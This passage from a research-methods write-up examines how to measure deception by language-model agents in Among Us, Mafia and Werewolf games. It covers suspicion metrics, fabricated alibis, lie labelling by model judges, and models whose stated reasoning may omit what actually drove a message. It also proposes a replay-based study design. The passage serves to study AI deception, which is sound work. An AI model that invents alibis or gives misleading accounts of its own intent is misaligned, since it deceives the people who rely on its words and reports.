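We should also expect a negative average from sensible listeners. Imagine 100 players, 25 of them impostors, whom everyone suspects at 25%. After a discussion, suspicion rises to 40% for half of them and falls to 10% for the other half. If these probabilities are accurate, the first group contains 20 impostors and the second contains 5. Average suspicion of an impostor is now

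(20 × 40% + 5 × 10%) / 25 = 34%

for a ΔS of −0.09. In general, the average ΔS can't be above zero if listeners' beliefs are well calibrated before and after a discussion and the later beliefs still take account of everything the listeners knew before it. The most that impostors can achieve against such listeners is to make the discussion uninformative. Mirakhor found that crewmates' stated beliefs after discussion were close to calibrated in the games between different models, so positive averages may have been out of reach there, unless the discussion made crewmates lose track of what they already knew.

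A replay would make ΔS much more useful because the researcher could calculate it once with the impostor's messages and once with neutral replacements. The difference would measure how much the impostor's own words changed suspicion.

AmongUs-X also helps its players lie and detect lies. The program offers an impostor three ready-made lies and rejects speeches that give the impostor away. With this check, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. The program also alerts listeners when a claim about someone's location conflicts with its records. If it flags conflicts that the listener couldn't have noticed, it exposes lies that might otherwise have worked.

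### Does asking change the answer?

A player who has just listed its suspicions might vote differently from one who hasn't. MafiaScope reduces this risk by questioning a copy of each player, so the question and answer don't enter the history the player uses in the game. Karpov and colleagues found that the Mafia won 70% of 120 games with questions and 74% of 120 games without. The similar rates are reassuring, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to 7 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect, perhaps one caused by a software fault.

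The answers are noisy. When the researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine points, 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions. Averaging several answers would reduce this noise. Even single answers had some predictive value, since the player next voted for its top suspect 86% of the time, compared with 24% by chance.

Stated confidence was less reliable. In one set of 30 games, when stated confidence in a role guess was 80% or more, it averaged 90%, but only 61% of those guesses were right. Calibration therefore needs checking in each new game and model, because the AmongUs-X result may not carry over.

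### Labelling statements and inferring intent

Labelling individual statements measures lying more directly. In *WOLF*, each speaker rates the honesty of its own statement, and every other player rates how deceptive it seems. *WOLF* classifies deceptive statements as omission, distortion, fabrication or misdirection. Over 100 games and 7,230 statements, werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns.

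The other players' accusations were right 71% to 73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was about 52%. If no more than 31% of statements were deceptive, calling every statement honest would be right at least 69% of the time, and accusations that are mostly right could only raise that accuracy. The 52% figure must therefore be based on a different sample or a different standard of truth.

Labels from a model judge need checking against human labels, and high agreement can mislead when one label dominates. Milkowski and Weninger report that Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 utterances, while two humans agreed with each other on 73%. But two judges labeling at random in the study's overall proportions would agree 84% of the time, because both would nearly always choose equivocation. The sample may have had a more even mix of labels, which would make 86% more impressive.

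The study's categories cover three kinds of deception and missing or unreadable text, but not honest statements. If the judge had no other option, it would have labeled a lot of ordinary vague talk as equivocation. This might help explain why equivocation had no detectable link with winning. Equivocation did rise with the number of ejections, but games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings and so more talk of every kind.

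A player's role doesn't establish whether a statement is deceptive. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,404 statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, and point out that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be wrong. Five language-model judges identified the speaker's side from a single statement with 61% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that wolves and villagers talk differently, but the judges weren't necessarily detecting lies, because wolves also know more and want different things.

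Correctly labeling a statement as false does not establish whether the speaker meant to deceive. Researchers often look for intent in a model's private reasoning, but the model may write a plausible account that leaves out what produced the message. It may do the same when asked directly about its intent.

Researchers could test for intention by changing the consequences of a message, in the spirit of Sahbane, Ward and Åslund's formal definition. They would give a werewolf the same situation twice, but in one version tell it that the votes are already in and nobody will read its message. If it invents an alibi only when someone can act on it, that is good evidence that it aimed to influence the other players. If it invents the alibi either way, it may just be writing what a werewolf typically says.

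### What to run on a limited budget

A designer who can't run every condition could stop each six-player Werewolf game after the first vote, which saves model calls and avoids differences in which games reach a second day. They would run silent games, games with checked factual reports and games with free chat, then replay 200 of the free-chat transcripts to fresh copies of the majority's voters.

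Each transcript needs three versions: one intact, one with neutral lines in place of both werewolves' messages, and one with neutral lines in place of two innocent players' messages. The third version is a control, because bland messages may attract suspicion no matter who sends them. With three voters, five repeats, and separate questions about votes and beliefs, the cost would be roughly as follows.

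| Part of the study | Main purpose | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 390 silent games | Baseline for actions alone | 3,500 |
| 390 games with checked reports | Gain from shared facts | 5,500 |
| 390 games with free chat | Effect of the remaining talk | 7,400 |
| 9,000 replayed votes | Effect of the werewolves' words on votes | 9,000 |
| 9,000 replayed belief questions | Effect of the same words on beliefs | 9,000 |

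The total is about 34,000 calls, less than a quarter of what He and colleagues used for their tournament. With 390 games per condition, the study could reliably detect a 10-point change in voting accuracy but easily miss a 7-point loss like the one in the invented example.

The strongest evidence of successful deception would be replays in which the werewolves' original messages made villagers vote for innocent players and believe them guilty more often than the neutral lines did. Researchers would still have to check that those messages were false or misleading, and could then run the test with unread messages on the speakers. If money is left over, unchecked reports should come next. Scripted opponents and secret votes can wait unless the study is mainly about ranking models or deceptive actions.
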